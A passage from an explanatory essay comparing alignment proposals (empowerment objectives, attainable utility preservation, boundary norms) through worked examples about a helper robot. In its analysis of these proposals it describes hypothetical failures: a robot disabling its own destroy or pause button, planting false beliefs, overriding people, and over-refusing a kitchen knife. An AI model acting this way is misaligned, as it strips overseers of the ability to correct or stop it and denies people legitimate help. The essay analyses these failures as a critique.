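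Heitzig and Potham write $X=2^W$ for each person's effective number of options and have the robot maximize $-\sum 1/X$ over people at each moment. Suppose Ann and Bob have two options each, for a total of −1. If the robot takes one of Ann's options, her term alone falls to −1. Bob's term is always negative, so giving him more options can't bring the total back up to −1. A similar rule discourages the robot from reducing people's power at one time to increase it much more at another. As a precaution similar to a quantilizer, the robot also chooses somewhat at random among good acts instead of always taking the best.

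They tested a simple version on a grid where a locked door separates a person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and received no reward for her reaching it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

Their analysis of other situations is more mixed. If a person gives wrong orders 10% of the time, the robot may ask for confirmation twice before doing something irreversible. It has a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons, because people can do more with a predictable machine. But it would usually disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and it might disable a pause button if it considered itself very useful. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. The robot doesn't need to know what people want, but it can still override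 them when its model predicts that this would make them more powerful.

### Preserving what was already possible

A robot that never tries to increase anyone's options may be less ambitious and safer. Turner developed attainable utility preservation with this aim before he wrote his story about training a diamond-loving robot. The primary paper is *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

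The designer gives the robot its main reward $R$ and a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't be anyone's real goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the robot could do at auxiliary goal $i$ if it took act $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The robot compares this with a default act $a_0$, such as doing nothing. With the scaling that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes, it maximizes

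$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes it more cautious.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and doing nothing would leave the robot able to score 10 on each. Digging by hand brings a reward of 3 and changes the scores to 10, 10 and 9. Blasting brings a reward of 4 but changes them to 10, 2 and 16. With $\lambda=3$, digging is worth $3-3\times 1/30=2.9$ and blasting is worth $4-3\times 14/30=2.6$, so the robot digs by hand. The formula penalizes both the fall to 2 and the rise to 16, and penalizing rises discourages the robot from accumulating power. Turner reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the method scales to complex environments.

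These scores measure what the robot can do, which may differ from what people can do. If blasting leaves rubble that the robot can climb over but a herder can't, the herder loses his path, but the penalty may hardly change.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a related method in 2020. Their agent gets extra reward if, after finishing its present task, it could still carry out other tasks it might be given later. A robot that might have to serve tea tomorrow then has a reason not to break the teapot today. But it could also have a reason to interfere with people. If someone is about to eat the last peach, and "serve a peach" is a possible future task, the robot might take the peach from her. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. She would have eaten the peach anyway, so the robot gets no extra reward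 for saving it.

### Boundaries

In a series of essays that began in 2022, Andrew Critch argued that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, the line between a living system and its surroundings. The system might be a cell, a person, a household or a country. He divides the boundary into a part that takes things in, such as the eyes and ears, and a part that acts outward, such as the hands. Outside influence should reach the inside only through the first part, and the inside should affect the world only through the second. An agent violates the boundary when it bypasses these parts. For example, a robot violates a household's boundary if it picks the lock instead of ringing the doorbell.

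The robot has to know whether a woman wants diamonds to decide whether to bring her any, but it can avoid breaking into her house by knowing only which house is hers and whether she let it in. People who want completely different things can also agree on a rule against burglary more easily than on what would be good for all of them. A boundary norm like this one could even suit an agent that hasn't yet settled its own goals, because the agent can stay out of other people's houses in the meantime.

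In the grid, however, a robot that only respects boundaries may leave the person standing behind the crate. Boundary norms are mostly prohibitions, so they work best alongside a separate reason to help. They also need exceptions, such as when someone has collapsed behind a locked door. Almost everything crosses boundaries a little. Sound from a mine enters every house in the valley, and whether it is loud enough to count as a violation depends partly on how much the residents mind. The robot therefore still needs to know something about their preferences.

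### When people's options conflict

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in many simulated grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of grids, depending on the conditions.

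The assistant's goal didn't include the bystander's options, so the harm was a side effect. Yang and colleagues compare the assistant to a scheduling program that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for one manager. They also found that a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, and that the amount of harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even in identical grids. Designers may therefore be able to reduce this harm by choosing a better objective.

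Heitzig and Potham's rule is one candidate because it counts everyone, but it has to settle conflicts by a formula. On Yang and colleagues' measure, moving a fence might lower a herder's score by 1 bit and raise a prospector's by 1 bit. Whether the robot should move it could depend on who was there first, who paid for the land or what they had agreed, and the measure includes none of these facts.

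Some people would also use their options to hurt others. Suppose Bob and Ann each have ten options, and a tool would give Bob an eleventh, which is to attack Ann and leave her with one. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the tool improves Bob's term from −1/10 to −1/11, a gain of about 0.009. An attack would worsen Ann's term from −1/10 to −1, a loss of 0.9. The robot should therefore withhold the tool if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 1%, which is sensible when the tool is an explosive.

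However, the robot deliberately forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals and treats all possible goals as equally likely. If attacking Ann is one of Bob's eleven possible goals, the robot gives it a probability of about 9% and would refuse to give him a kitchen knife. The model's allowance for habits and social norms could lower this probability, since most people don't attack their neighbors, but the robot would then be relying on predictions about people again.

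Many people also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child, which limits where they can go on vacation. An assistant that cared only about their empowerment might try to stop them. It might also try to stop someone who wants to marry, keep a promise or give up gambling. An assistant can avoid this mistake by letting people limit their own options, but it then has to recognize when a choice is really theirs.

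### Finding options and people in a world model

The robot needs to know less about people's wishes to follow the rules in this section, but the pointers problem applies to "option", "person" and "boundary" as much as to "diamond".

Suppose a woman is in a room with two locked exits. Unlocking both gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot instead brings her ten coins that she can arrange as heads or tails, she can produce $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different states, which is 10 bits, so by the formula the coins are ten times as empowering as the exits. A tray of sand would score even higher if the robot's model of the world were fine enough to distinguish the sand's arrangements. The formula counts differences between states whether or not they matter to her, and the robot was supposed to be able to help her without knowing which ones do.

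Heitzig and Potham partly avoid this by defining goals as events, each of which can cover many states. They say that treating each state as a separate goal would work badly when the robot refines its world model. They hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about the kinds of things people want. That seems a reasonable way to exclude arrangements of sand, but it makes what the robot counts as an option depend on a learned concept, which can go wrong in the same ways as a learned concept of diamond.

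The robot must also identify the people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that determining who counts as human may be a problem in very large settings. The robot's calculations leave out anyone it fails to recognize as a person. Myers and colleagues add that reversing one sign in their method would produce an "assistant" that minimizes someone's empowerment, and that a government could use such an assistant against its opponents.

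Boundaries are sometimes easier to find. Walls and skin are physical things that people with different values can all recognize, and an engineer can test whether the robot stops at a locked door. But a herder's customary path to water may have no fence or sign. A robot whose model represents the path as bare ground could build across it without detecting a boundary.
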